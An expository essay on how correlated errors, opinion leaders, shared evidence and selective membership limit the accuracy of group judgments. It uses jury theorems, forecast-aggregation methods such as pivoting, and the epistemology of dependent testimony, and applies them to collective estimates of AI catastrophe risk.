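If the leader is no better than a coin toss, each voter is right 55% of the time, but a majority vote among thousands of them is right only 50% of the time.

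The covariance between two votes is π²p̂(1 − p̂), whatever the voters' own competence. When voters differ in competence, every pair therefore has the same covariance, although the correlation varies from pair to pair. This makes covariance convenient for inferring the leader's influence from voting records.

In practice π probably depends on p̂, since people prefer to follow someone who is usually right. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, build this into the model and conclude that better leaders can produce worse majorities. In their example, private signals are right 55% of the time. Voters copy a leader who is right 80% of the time with probability 0.20, and one who is right only 60% of the time with probability 0.05. The first probability is above the threshold of 0.09, so the better leader's majority can never be much more reliable than she is. The second is below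 it, so the accuracy of the worse leader's majority approaches 100% as voters are added, overtaking the better leader's at roughly a hundred voters.

Copying can be rational for each person who does it. If a voter who is right 60% of the time knows that the leader is right 70% of the time and has nothing else to go on, he should adopt her answer when they disagree. If all 101 voters reason this way, each one's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the majority's falls from 98% to 70%. This is a clear case of the fundamental tension between competence and independence that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe in their working paper *Jury Theorems*.

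Cato and Inoue's paradox requires voters whose private signals are better than chance and a group large enough for those signals to add up. A committee of nine does better with the better leader. The paradox also requires voters to know how good their leaders are. An author's past record on questions with known answers would show this, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, so readers may follow whoever writes most persuasively.

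### Several leaders

The AI risk community has more than one influential author. Goodin and Spiekermann's chapter *Following Leaders*, in their 2018 book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, concludes that the effect of several leaders depends on how competent they are, how many voters follow each, and whether the leaders tend to be right on the same questions. Many reasonably competent and uncorrelated leaders can be fairly harmless.

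Suppose each voter follows one leader and copies that leader with probability 0.5, while private signals and leaders are all right 60% of the time. The leaders are independent of one another and have equal followings. The results for a very large group are as follows:

| Independent leaders | Majority right | Judges, by majority vote | Judges, by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1 | 4 |
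| 3 | 64.8% | 3 | 12 |
| 7 | 90.4% | about 40 | 28 |

With three leaders, the majority is right when at least two of them are, so the whole electorate does exactly as well as its three leaders voting alone. With seven, three correct leaders are enough, because the voters who think for themselves tend to be right and four mistaken leaders cannot outweigh them. The vote is worth far fewer judges than the average when there are three leaders, but more than the average when there are seven.

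The benefit disappears if the leaders always give the same answer. Karge and colleagues point out that such leaders are equivalent to one leader with all their followers combined. This matters for Yudkowsky and Bostrom because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws on some of Yudkowsky's ideas.

Leaders who always disagree with each other do the least harm to a majority vote. If two of them split the voters equally, one leads half the voters to the right answer on every question and the other leads half to the wrong one. The copied votes cancel, so the voters' private signals determine the result. With the numbers above, on every question 55% of voters are right, and the majority of a large group is always right. Unequal followings also do no harm in the long run, as long as each leader has less than 60% of the voters. A prominent critic with a large audience could therefore make the community's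 majority more reliable even if he were wrong more often than not.

### What average correlation leaves out

Several theorems replace the leader with a general limit on how strongly votes may be correlated. Krishna Ladha proved one of the first in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström state it as a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right:

$$P\ge\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Ladha assumes only that voters are right more than half the time on average. The bound needs no information about the votes beyond each voter's accuracy and the correlation of each pair, which together determine σ². Positive correlations raise σ² and weaken the guarantee, while negative ones strengthen it. (Arrhenius and Markström write that the bound falls to zero for their jury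 in which a bare majority is always right. In fact it equals 1, since the number of correct votes in that jury never varies.)

For a large group whose voters are equally competent and share a single ρ, the bound becomes (p − ½)²/[ρp(1 − p) + (p − ½)²]. It guarantees that the majority is at least as accurate as one voter whenever ρ is no more than (1 − 1/(2p))². This limit is the square of the opinion leader threshold because a leader at the threshold lowers the majority's accuracy as far as that amount of correlation allows. At p = 0.6 and a ρ of 1/36, for example, the bound guarantees 60%, and a leader with π just above 1/6 produces a majority that is right exactly 60% of the time.

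At higher correlations the bound says much less. All three groups below have voters who are right 60% of the time and an error correlation of 0.25 between every pair, so each has an averaging ceiling of four judges:

| What the voters share | A large majority is right |
|---|---|
| A source that misleads everyone on 1 question in 7. On the other questions, voters are independently right 70% of the time. | 86% |
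| An opinion leader who is right 60% of the time and whom each voter copies with probability 0.5. | 60% |
| A source that gives everyone the right answer on 3 questions in 11. On the other questions, voters are independently right 45% of the time. | 27% |

Ladha's bound is 14% for all three, which is correct but of little use here. Pairwise correlations describe how often two voters err together, but a majority fails only when more than half the voters do. How often that happens also depends on correlations among three or more voters, which can't be determined from the pairwise figures. An analyst who knew the exact ρ for the AI risk community therefore still couldn't tell which row of the table applied to it.

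According to Karge, Serguei Kaniovski's *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's jury theorem* (2010) characterizes joint distributions of votes under which correlation makes a jury better or worse, depending on the voters' competence. The leader model contains examples of both. The majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 2% of the time. If they copied an equally poor leader half the time, the majority would be right 40% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström cite Kaniovski for the point that groups with different correlations can have equally accurate majorities. In the leader model with p = 0.6, increasing π from just above 1/6 to 1 raises ρ from 0.03 to 1, but the majority of a large group is still right 60% of the time.

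Marcus Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) limits the average covariance between voters and lets their competence vary, though Karge and colleagues note that he requires each voter to be reliable. If the average covariance shrinks to zero as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles at its expected value, which is above one half, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right. The condition suits a society in which each person talks to a few neighbours, because most pairs of people in a large population then have no connection.

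A large vote will succeed if the average covariance shrinks to zero as the group grows. A community with one famous author doesn't meet this condition, because the covariance she creates is the same for every pair, however many people join. But the majority still converges when π is below the threshold, as it is at 0.1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### A majority that hardly improves with size

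A majority's accuracy can stop improving as voters are added, even if no voter copies another. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) describes an election in which a number t is first drawn at random between ε and 1, with every value equally likely. Each voter then independently votes for the better candidate with probability t. One can think of t as the quality of the evidence in circulation, which helps on some questions and misleads on others.

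Averaged over all elections, a voter is right with probability ½ + ε/2, which is 60% when ε is 0.2. A quarter of the time, t falls between 0.8 and 1, and the majority is almost sure to be right. The rest of the time, t falls between 0.2 and 0.8 and is as likely to be below one half as above it, so the majority is right half the time. However many voters there are, the majority can't be right more than 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time, which is only 2.5 percentage points better than a single voter.

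The averaging formula gives this group a ceiling of 4.5 judges, but its majority never does as well as three independent voters. Häggström and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the information, not the voting rule. Someone who saw every ballot, and initially thought each candidate equally likely to be the better one, could do no better than side with the majority. But in the opinion leader's group, the same person could tell from the size of the majority whether the leader is right.

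They also found a measure that does settle whether a large majority converges. They call it a voter's effect: the probability that the majority is right when that voter is right, minus the probability that it is right when he is wrong. If every voter is right with probability p above one half and no effect exceeds δ, the majority is right with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{p-\tfrac12}$$

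When p = 0.6 and no voter's effect exceeds 0.01, the majority is guaranteed to be right 97.6% of the time. Conversely, if the majority is almost always right, it must be right even when a given voter is wrong, so that voter's effect must be small.

A voter's effect can be large even if he has no power to change the result. When all voters copy one author, changing one ballot would not change the result, but each voter's effect is 1 because he is wrong exactly when the majority is wrong. When voters copy her half the time, each voter's effect in a large group is 0.5, and adding voters does not reduce it. When they copy her a tenth of the time, the effect falls to about 0.001 with 1,001 voters.

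## Where correlated errors come from

When people copy an opinion leader, their errors become correlated. But people who copy nobody can also make similar errors if they read the same data, accept the same argument or learn the same method. Splitting each judge's error into two parts helps show how much these shared sources reduce a group's accuracy.

### Shared and private error

We can write judge i's error on a question as eᵢ = s + uᵢ, where the shared error s is the same for every judge and the private error uᵢ is specific to judge i. Over many questions, s has variance σs² and each uᵢ has variance σe². We also assume that private errors are unrelated to s and to one another.

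Each judge's error then has variance σs² + σe². The product of two judges' errors is (s + uᵢ)(s + uⱼ). Multiplied out, it has four terms, and the three that contain a private error average zero. What remains is s², so the covariance is σs². Dividing it by the variance gives

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The effective number therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ, which equals 1 + σe²/σs². If the typical shared error is 5 percentage points and the typical private error is 10, the variances are 25 and 100, so ρ is 0.2 and the effective number is at most 5.

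Under this formula, the effective number of judges can rise even as the group's average becomes less accurate. Suppose the judges become careless and their typical private error doubles to 20 points. The error correlation falls to 0.06 and the ceiling rises to 17. For a group of 100, the effective number rises from 4.8 to 14.7, but the typical error of the group's average also rises, from 5.1 to 5.4 points.

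The effective number rises when a group's members get worse because it compares the group with independent judges who are only as good as those members. It therefore doesn't measure a group's quality, and it is useful for comparing two groups only if their members are about equally accurate. Broomell and Budescu found the same effect in their model of expert opinion, where unreliable experts look less correlated, and remarked that no reasonable decision maker would seek out unreliable experts for that reason.

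### One question has one shared error

On a single question, a shared error shifts every answer by the same amount, so the spread of answers reflects only private errors. Suppose 1,000 members of the AI risk community estimate the chance of a catastrophe, with a shared error of +12 percentage points and a typical private error of 10. A pollster who treated their estimates as independent would calculate a margin of error of about 0.6 points for the average, but the average would be about 12 points too high.

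Correlation between judges' errors appears only across many questions. The same judges might all be 12 points too high on one question, 4 too low on the next and 3 too high on another, so their errors rise and fall together over the series.

An error correlation is measured across a set of questions, so an analyst who applies it to AI catastrophe has to assume that the shared error on that question is typical of the set. This could easily be false. Forecasters might share little error about next year's test scores, which they can compare with a long series of earlier scores, but a lot about whether people could keep control of a machine that nobody has built.

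### Facts, arguments, concepts and methods

Broomell and Budescu quote two earlier explanations of why experts' opinions are correlated. Winkler wrote in 1981 that experts often have common training, see the same data and use similar aids, such as statistical procedures. Morris added in 1986 that experts read one another's reports and discuss their views openly. In AI risk, what people share falls roughly into facts, arguments, concepts and methods.

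Forecasters of AI progress often use the same published test scores. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score would overstate its ability, and everyone who relied on that score would overestimate the pace of progress.

People can also share an argument while disagreeing about the facts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any final goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. One reader may expect such an AI in 2030 and another in 2090, but if a step in the argument fails, both have overestimated the danger for the same reason.

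Shared concepts are harder to detect because they affect which possibilities people consider. Someone who pictures advanced AI as a single agent with a single goal may never ask what could go wrong when thousands of ordinary systems interact. She may hold this picture without having accepted any argument for it, or even noticing it.

One way to estimate the risk is to divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the results. If people who use this method with six steps tend to make each probability a tenth too low, their final estimates will be 47% too low. They will share this error even if they each chose different steps.

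Making a shared error private is quite different from adding noise. In the earlier example, the shared variance was 25 and the private variance 100. Suppose a common argument accounts for 12 of the 25. If each judge instead worked out an argument of her own, just as fallible but unrelated to anyone else's, those 12 units would become private. No individual would be any more accurate. But ρ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.1, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 9.6, and a large group's typical error would shrink from 5 points to 3.6. (A reader who only checks the common argument may change much less.)

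### Experts who read the same cues

Broomell and Budescu's model shows how people can have highly correlated opinions even if they have no source in common. Each expert forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of cues, which are pieces of information such as medical tests or economic indicators, and then adds some random noise. The correlation between two experts depends on five things:

- the number of cues;
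- how strongly the cues are correlated with one another;
- how unequally each expert weights them;
- how similar the two experts' weights are;
- the ratio δ of an expert's noise variance to the variance of her noise-free opinion.

If every pair of cues has correlation ρc, the experts' weights on cue i are wᵢ and vᵢ, and both experts are equally noisy and weight the cues equally unevenly, the correlation between their opinions is

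$$\frac{\rho_c+(1-\rho_c)\sum_i w_iv_i}{\left[\rho_c+(1-\rho_c)\sum_i w_i^2\right](1+\delta)}$$

If both experts give every cue the same weight, this reduces to 1/(1 + δ), which is again the formula for shared and private error, with noise as the private part.

Now suppose there are eight cues, and one expert averages four of them while another averages the other four. If the cues have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 and δ is 1/9, the two opinions still have a correlation of 0.72, even though the experts share no cues. If the cues were uncorrelated, it would be zero. So two people who learned about AI risk from entirely different books could have nearly the same opinion if those books drew on one another or on the same evidence.

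Broomell and Budescu found that in most realistic cases, the correlation between experts' opinions depends more on how correlated their cues are than on how the experts weight them. They simulated groups of 1,000 experts who weighted eight cues by different rules, and large differences in the weights changed the correlation between opinions only slightly. An outsider who wants less correlated advisers should therefore look for people who use different information rather than people who weigh the same information differently.

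Broomell and Budescu also tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball players, who estimated the value of real players from a few statistics. One group saw four statistics with an average correlation of 0.74, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.88. Another group saw five statistics with an average correlation of 0.27, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.61. The model came within 0.08 of the observed value in all four groups, but its weights and noise came from the same people's estimates, which makes the fit less impressive. The correlation between the statistics also didn't fully determine how similar the estimates were, since a set with a correlation of 0.49 produced more similar estimates than a set with a correlation of 0.61.

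These figures are for opinions rather than errors, so they include agreement that comes from following the truth. Broomell and Budescu remove that part with a standard formula. If each expert's opinions have correlation r with the truth, and two experts' opinions have correlation c with each other, the correlation that remains once the truth is fixed is (c − r²)/(1 − r²). In the baseball study, r averaged 0.66 and c about 0.73, so roughly 0.5 remains. Following the truth would by itself have produced a correlation of r², or about 0.44, more than half of the 0.73. Using 0.73 instead of 0.5 would have lowered the ceiling on the effective number from 2 to 1.4.

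### A jury that sees only one body of evidence

Condorcet's theorem requires votes to be independent once the truth is fixed. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries almost never meet this condition. If we know for certain that a defendant is guilty, and then learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", we can infer that the evidence in court was very misleading. The eleventh juror will probably vote "not guilty" too, so the ten votes help predict hers even though we already know the truth.

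In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence, so the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. The evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal observer.

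As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its probability of being right approaches, but never exceeds, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads 10% of the time, and each juror interprets it as the ideal observer would 60% of the time. A single juror is then right 58% of the time and a very large jury 90%. The error correlation between two jurors is only 0.015, which would look negligible in any realistic record of votes.

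The cap also limits how much an outsider can learn from a unanimous vote. Suppose he is initially 20% confident that the defendant is guilty. If ten jurors with independent evidence, each right 60% of the time, all voted "guilty", his confidence should rise to 94%. With the shared evidence above, it should rise to only 66%, and no unanimous jury, however large, could raise it above 69%. Dietrich and List note that if a court convicts only when it is at least 95% confident of guilt, not even ten million unanimous jurors would be enough.

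In a large group with an opinion leader, the size of the majority can show whether she is right. Here it can't show whether the evidence is misleading, because about 60% of jurors side with the ideal observer either way.

Courts forbid jurors to use outside evidence, but AI researchers can run their own experiments. The cap applies strictly only to people whose evidence is all public. For them, it can rise with new experiments but not with new members.

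### Common causes that are not evidence

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) extends this reasoning to anything that affects more than one person's opinion. In one of its examples, jurors view the defendant more kindly on sunny days, so their votes are correlated even though the weather is not evidence and no juror has influenced another. A dramatic week of AI news might affect forecasters in the same way.

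Opinions are provably independent once every common cause is fixed, provided that no one's opinion influences anyone else's. This result supports splitting error into a shared part, which the common causes produce, and a private part, which is what remains. But the AI risk community doesn't meet the condition, because its members publish their estimates and read one another's. One person's private mistake can therefore become part of everyone's shared error.

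Dietrich and Spiekermann define a problem as the truth together with everything that influences more than one person's judgment, so the same question with different shared evidence is a different problem. A problem is easy if each person is more likely than not to get it right, and hard if each is more likely to get it wrong. Doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative face a hard problem, however skilled they are. If each person is right with probability p on every easy problem and 1 − p on every hard one, the majority of a large enough group is right almost exactly as often as problems are easy.

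Larger groups are more accurate in this model as long as most problems are easy. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this conclusion is fragile. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and each person gets them right 95% of the time, while the other 40% are hard and each person gets them right 45% of the time. One person is then right on 75% of problems. A majority vote in a very large group is right on only 60%, because each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on a hard problem, which makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on it.

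The analysis also assumes that opinions do not change the truth. A widely believed forecast of a bank run can cause one. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe might prevent one if they persuade governments or companies to take precautions. A low rate of catastrophe would then not prove that the forecasters had been wrong.

### Counting shared information twice

Averaging is a poor way to combine the opinions of people who share information, because it counts the shared information once for each person. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) analyzes how a decision maker should combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information, both for normally distributed quantities and for events that either happen or don't.

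Two experts might each estimate a coin's unknown bias by reporting the share of heads in 20 flips, ten of which they both saw. Averaging their reports gives the ten shared flips half the weight and each expert's other ten a quarter. But all 30 flips are equally informative, so each set of ten should get a third.

Plain averaging loses little information with two experts but a lot with many. Suppose 100 experts have all seen the same ten flips, and each has seen ten more that no one else saw. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so their plain average is worth 1.98 independent experts. Together they have seen 1,010 different flips, which is as much information as 50.5 independent experts would have. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the plain average, and the group may have far more information than that average captures.

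An analyst who knew the result of the ten common flips could recover most of that information. With so many experts, the share of heads in all their private flips would be almost exactly the coin's true rate, and the plain average of their estimates would lie halfway between that rate and the share of heads in the common flips. Doubling the average and subtracting the common share would give nearly the true rate. Usually, though, the analyst has only the estimates and doesn't know what evidence the experts share.

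### Asking judges what the others will say

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a correction called pivoting, in which each judge gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. Judges know something about what the others have seen, so they rely more on shared information when guessing the average than when making their own estimates. The gap between the average guess and the average estimate shows which way the shared information has pulled the group. Pivoting needs no record of past forecasts, which makes it attractive for forecasting AI catastrophe.

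Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, sets out the reasoning for judges who use their information well. Let S be the value that the shared information suggests, T the truth, and w the weight that each judge gives to private information. In a large group the private information averages out to T, so

$$\text{average estimate}=(1-w)S+wT$$

A judge who has to guess the others' estimates knows that they have also seen S. She hasn't seen their private information, and the best prediction she can make of it is her own estimate of the truth. Averaged over all judges, this gives

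$$\text{average guess}=(1-w)S+w\times\text{average estimate}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$\text{average estimate}-\text{average guess}=w\,(T-\text{average estimate})$$

The gap is therefore w times the amount by which the average estimate falls short of the truth.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. All the judges see a misleading sample with 40% heads, and each also sees a private sample of the same size, so w is 0.5. Three of them might answer as follows:

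| Judge | Heads in private sample | Estimate | Guess at others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 45% |

Adding more judges like these would leave the average estimate at 50%, ten points too low. The average guess is 45%. An analyst who knew that w was 0.5 could divide the five-point gap between the two averages by 0.5 and add the result to the average estimate, which gives the true figure of 60%.

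Analysts rarely know w, so Palley and Soll's simplest version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap only once, which gives 55% here. In theory, this removes a fraction w of the error, or less if some judges have no private information. Since w can't be more than 1, it never overcorrects. If only half the judges had private information, and gave it half the weight in their estimates, the pivot would remove a quarter of the error.

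The pivoting method first appeared in a dissertation by Palley (2016), *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, which reported one experiment with controlled information and two with real-world forecasts. In the controlled experiment, participants predicted how many heads a biased coin would produce in 100 flips, after seeing some flips that everyone saw and sometimes others that only they saw. Palley and Soll concluded that pivoting can significantly outperform the simple average.

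Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reanalysed their data and tested a bolder correction, which adds the gap twice. He proved that in a large crowd of the kind the theory describes, this is the biggest multiple that can never be expected to do worse than the plain average. The table gives the typical error of each method (the root mean squared error), in percentage points for the coins:

| Task | Plain average | Gap added once | Gap added twice |
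|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, every judge had a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some judges had a private sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some judges all saw the same extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% when every judge had a private sample, but by only 7% for grocery prices, the only one of these tasks that used ordinary knowledge. Rilling's version beat the plain average in all twelve data sets he examined, from calorie counts to general knowledge. In nine of them, the multiple that would have worked best was more than two, so real judges' guesses contained too little correction for the information they shared.

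The third row most closely resembles a community of insiders. Some judges knew more than the rest, but those judges all had the same extra information. The minimal pivot reduced the error by 8%, which Rilling's test could not reliably distinguish from chance. The pivot can move the average toward what the insiders know, but it cannot correct a mistake in their common source.

Judges can also share an assumption without recognising it as one. In the coin study, both the estimates and the guesses drifted toward 50%. Palley and Soll suspect that participants already believed coins are fair. Their correction, pivoting, helped most with nearly fair coins and least with heavily biased ones. If an assumption shifts estimates and guesses by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, so pivoting doesn't remove the error. Shared concepts about AI may well have the same effect, since people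 who have never noticed a concept can't allow for its effect on others.

Peker's version also raises a practical difficulty, because it encourages honesty by paying judges according to the accuracy of both their answers. An organiser could score guesses about the average immediately, but could not pay anyone for correctly predicting a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Pivoting fails completely when judges have no private information. Suppose ten people all took their 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the same essay, and each knows that the others read it too. Each will estimate 20% and guess that the average estimate is 20%. The gap between the two numbers is zero, so the corrected figure is also 20%, whatever the true risk is.

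## Whether a reader who checked the argument adds a judge

A member of the AI risk community might object that she didn't just copy the essay's 20%, but agreed after checking the argument and finding no mistakes. A critic could answer that a thousand readers of one essay still hold only one opinion. She could reply that a proof deserves more trust after a thousand mathematicians have read it than when only its author has. Both have a point, and a likelihood ratio shows what their disagreement depends on.

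### When a follower's agreement is evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how much the number of experts on each side should sway a novice, who can't judge the subject himself. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, which makes them exactly as reliable as he is. But a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from his followers' opinions.

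Suppose a leader X and a follower Y both accept a claim H. By Bayes' theorem, the novice should multiply his odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. For the two acceptances together, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(X\text{ accepts}\mid H)}{P(X\text{ accepts}\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\text{ accepts}\mid X\text{ accepts},\,H)}{P(Y\text{ accepts}\mid X\text{ accepts},\,\text{not }H)}$$

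The first fraction is the evidence from the leader alone, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower accepts everything the leader accepts, so the second fraction is 1 and his agreement doesn't change the novice's odds. The fraction is also 1 if the follower accepts only 80% or 40% of the leader's claims, as long as he accepts true and false ones at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to accept the leader's claim when it is true than when it is false.

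Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. The follower can reach the claim without relying on the leader, for example by running his own experiment. Or he can listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections she never considered, and find that those objections fail. The member who checked the essay claims to have done the second.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know how experts reached their opinions may treat the experts as independent until he learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have so often been influenced by the same third expert. Outsiders already know of such influences in the AI risk community, so they couldn't assume independence even under Pollock's rule.

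### Copying, vetting and checking

Two critics of this view, David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, argue that a follower can add evidence even if his opinion depends on the leader's. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless and gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts on each side. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's 2012 book *What to Believe Now*, sets out an argument for this and finds it persuasive. People who can't settle a question themselves may still be able to tell who can, an ability that Coady calls meta-expertise.

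Suppose that most climate scientists accept human-caused warming only because a few colleagues do, while the few dissenters have each studied the evidence themselves. According to Coady, a layperson should still side with the majority, because climate scientists know whose work to trust.

Meta-expertise satisfies Goldman's condition, but it can add only limited evidence. Suppose half of all authors are good, meaning they are right 80% of the time, and the other half are right 50% of the time. An outsider who can't tell them apart should give an author's claim a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Suppose a reader who follows 70% of good authors and 30% of poor ones decides to follow this author without looking at her argument. His decision raises the ratio to 2.45, an increase by a factor of 1.32. No number of such readers can raise it above 4, because they can establish only that she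 is a good author, and good authors are wrong 20% of the time.

Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades to show what is right in Goldman's principle. In a typical cascade, people answer in turn, and each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. If the first two give the same answer, the third should give it too, even if his own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person can see this, so she learns nothing from the third and follows the first two as well. Even if a thousand people answer, their answers then reflect only two clues. Readers who see a forum's verdict on an essay before they read it are in a similar position.

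Coady defends rumours by appealing to another kind of filter. He argues that if people pass on only the rumours they find plausible, a rumour that has spread widely has survived many judgments. Alexandra objects that people who share false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as many in medieval Europe did with the blood libel against Jews. Workplace rumours are an exception, since they tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they spread.

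Workers have a stake in the truth, several of them usually know something relevant, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. Members of the AI risk community also have a stake and know one another's reputations, but none of them has seen whether people can keep control of a machine far more capable than themselves.

Lackey's argument concerns epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and reason equally well. She challenges the assumption that several peers who disagree with someone count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent, as Christensen and Lackey (2013) explain in their *Introduction* to a volume on disagreement. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, reconstructs her reasoning with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement is some evidence for the answer if he first checked it, or at least considered whether Beth was reliable.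 If he copied blindly, his agreement is none, but then he was not reasoning as well as Beth and so was not her peer. Lackey therefore thinks nobody needs a rule that discounts dependent peers.

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone reasons well and nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female, because only two methods were used, however many people used them.

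The chicken case is a reason to doubt that a member who checked the essay adds a judge. Readers who check Yudkowsky's arguments about AI using the lessons on clear thinking in his Sequences may work alone and carefully and still all miss the same flaw.

Barnett judges whether a second opinion adds evidence by asking whether an outsider could have predicted it from the first. If the outsider could have been certain that Chad would agree with Beth, Chad's agreement adds nothing. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six and work independently, their agreement raises the outsider's confidence from 83% to 96%. Barnett also considers a Chad who copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. Assuming that he never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the outsider's confidence to 91%. Checking therefore adds evidence,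 but less than solving the problem independently.

A reader's agreement with Yudkowsky is informative only if she disagrees with him more often when he is wrong than when he is right. Disagreeing often isn't enough. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, gives the opposite of Beth's answer on a six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but an outsider who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing new from Chad's.

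Barnett adds that dependence is a property of each opinion, not of the person who holds it. Someone may have copied Bostrom's view of why machines would seek resources but worked out her own view of how fast AI will improve. She could then count as an additional judge on the second question but not on the first.

### Ten readers of one argument

In the Barnett case most like an essay and its readers, Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. The value of his agreement depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely to accept a bad one.

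Suppose 80% of careful readers accept a sound argument, one whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them, and 60% accept an unsound one. Each acceptance then carries a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If ten readers judge independently and all accept, the ratios multiply to about 18. An outsider who gave the argument a 10% chance of being sound should raise this to 13% after one acceptance and to 66% after ten. (An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so these are not probabilities of catastrophe.)

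Now suppose that two thirds of unsound arguments have a flaw that careful readers can't see, so 80% of readers accept them, the same share as for a sound argument. The other third have a visible flaw, and only 20% of readers accept them. Overall, readers still accept unsound arguments 60% of the time, so one acceptance still has a ratio of 1.33. But ten acceptances together have a ratio of only 1.5, and a thousand would have the same ratio. The outsider's 10% rises to 14% and stays there, because acceptances can rule out only visible flaws.

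Some flaws, such as leaving out a complication, make an argument more persuasive. Suppose half of unsound arguments have such a flaw and 90% of readers accept them, while 30% accept the other half. The average acceptance rate is again 60%.

| Readers, all of whom accept | Independent readers | Two thirds of flaws invisible | Half of flaws persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
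| 5 | 4.2 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.50 | 0.62 |

In the last column, ten acceptances out of ten are evidence against the argument, because unanimous acceptance is more likely for a persuasive mistake than for a sound argument. Someone who studied readers one at a time could not tell the three columns apart without also knowing how often readers err together, which is the shared error described in the earlier sections.

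### Readers who leave

These ratios apply only if the outsider hears from every reader. In the independent case, a rejection has a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so it counts for more than an acceptance. If eight readers out of ten accept, the combined ratio is 2.5, and if six accept, it is 0.35. An outsider who hears only from those who accept would calculate about 10 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, overstating the support in the first and mistaking evidence against the argument for support in the second.

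On a forum about AI risk, readers who reject the basic argument have little reason to stay. If they all leave, everyone who remains accepts it, whether or not it is sound. By Barnett's test, each member's acceptance then adds no evidence, because an outsider could have predicted it from her membership. The forum's size doesn't show whether the argument is sound either, since five thousand members could be 80% of 6,250 readers of a sound argument or 60% of 8,333 readers of an unsound one.

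A few dissenters usually stay, but they don't restore much of the information. Suppose half of the readers who accept the argument join the forum, along with 5% of those who reject it. A poll of members would find 98% acceptance if the argument were sound and 94% if it were not. The gap was 20 percentage points among readers but is only four among members. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because if 13% of those who reject the argument joined instead of 5%, the poll would find 94% acceptance for a sound argument too.

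The informative figure is the share of all careful readers who accept the argument. To measure it, a researcher would have to choose readers before they had shown any interest in the subject, record their opinions, have them read the text, and ask again. She would also have to follow up with those who stopped halfway, and use a test of careful reading that both critics and supporters could pass. If supporters treat rejection as proof that a reader hasn't understood, the share of careful readers who accept will be 100% regardless of how good the argument is.

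Students who have to read the text for a course are fairly close to an unselected group of readers, because they didn't choose it, although they may defer to the teacher. Specialists whom a funder pays to review an argument are more likely to find a flaw, and they get paid whatever they conclude, but the funder picks them. A reading group is useful if its organiser kept the list of everyone who signed up, including those who stopped coming, but people who sign up are already interested. Surveying forum members is easiest but least informative.

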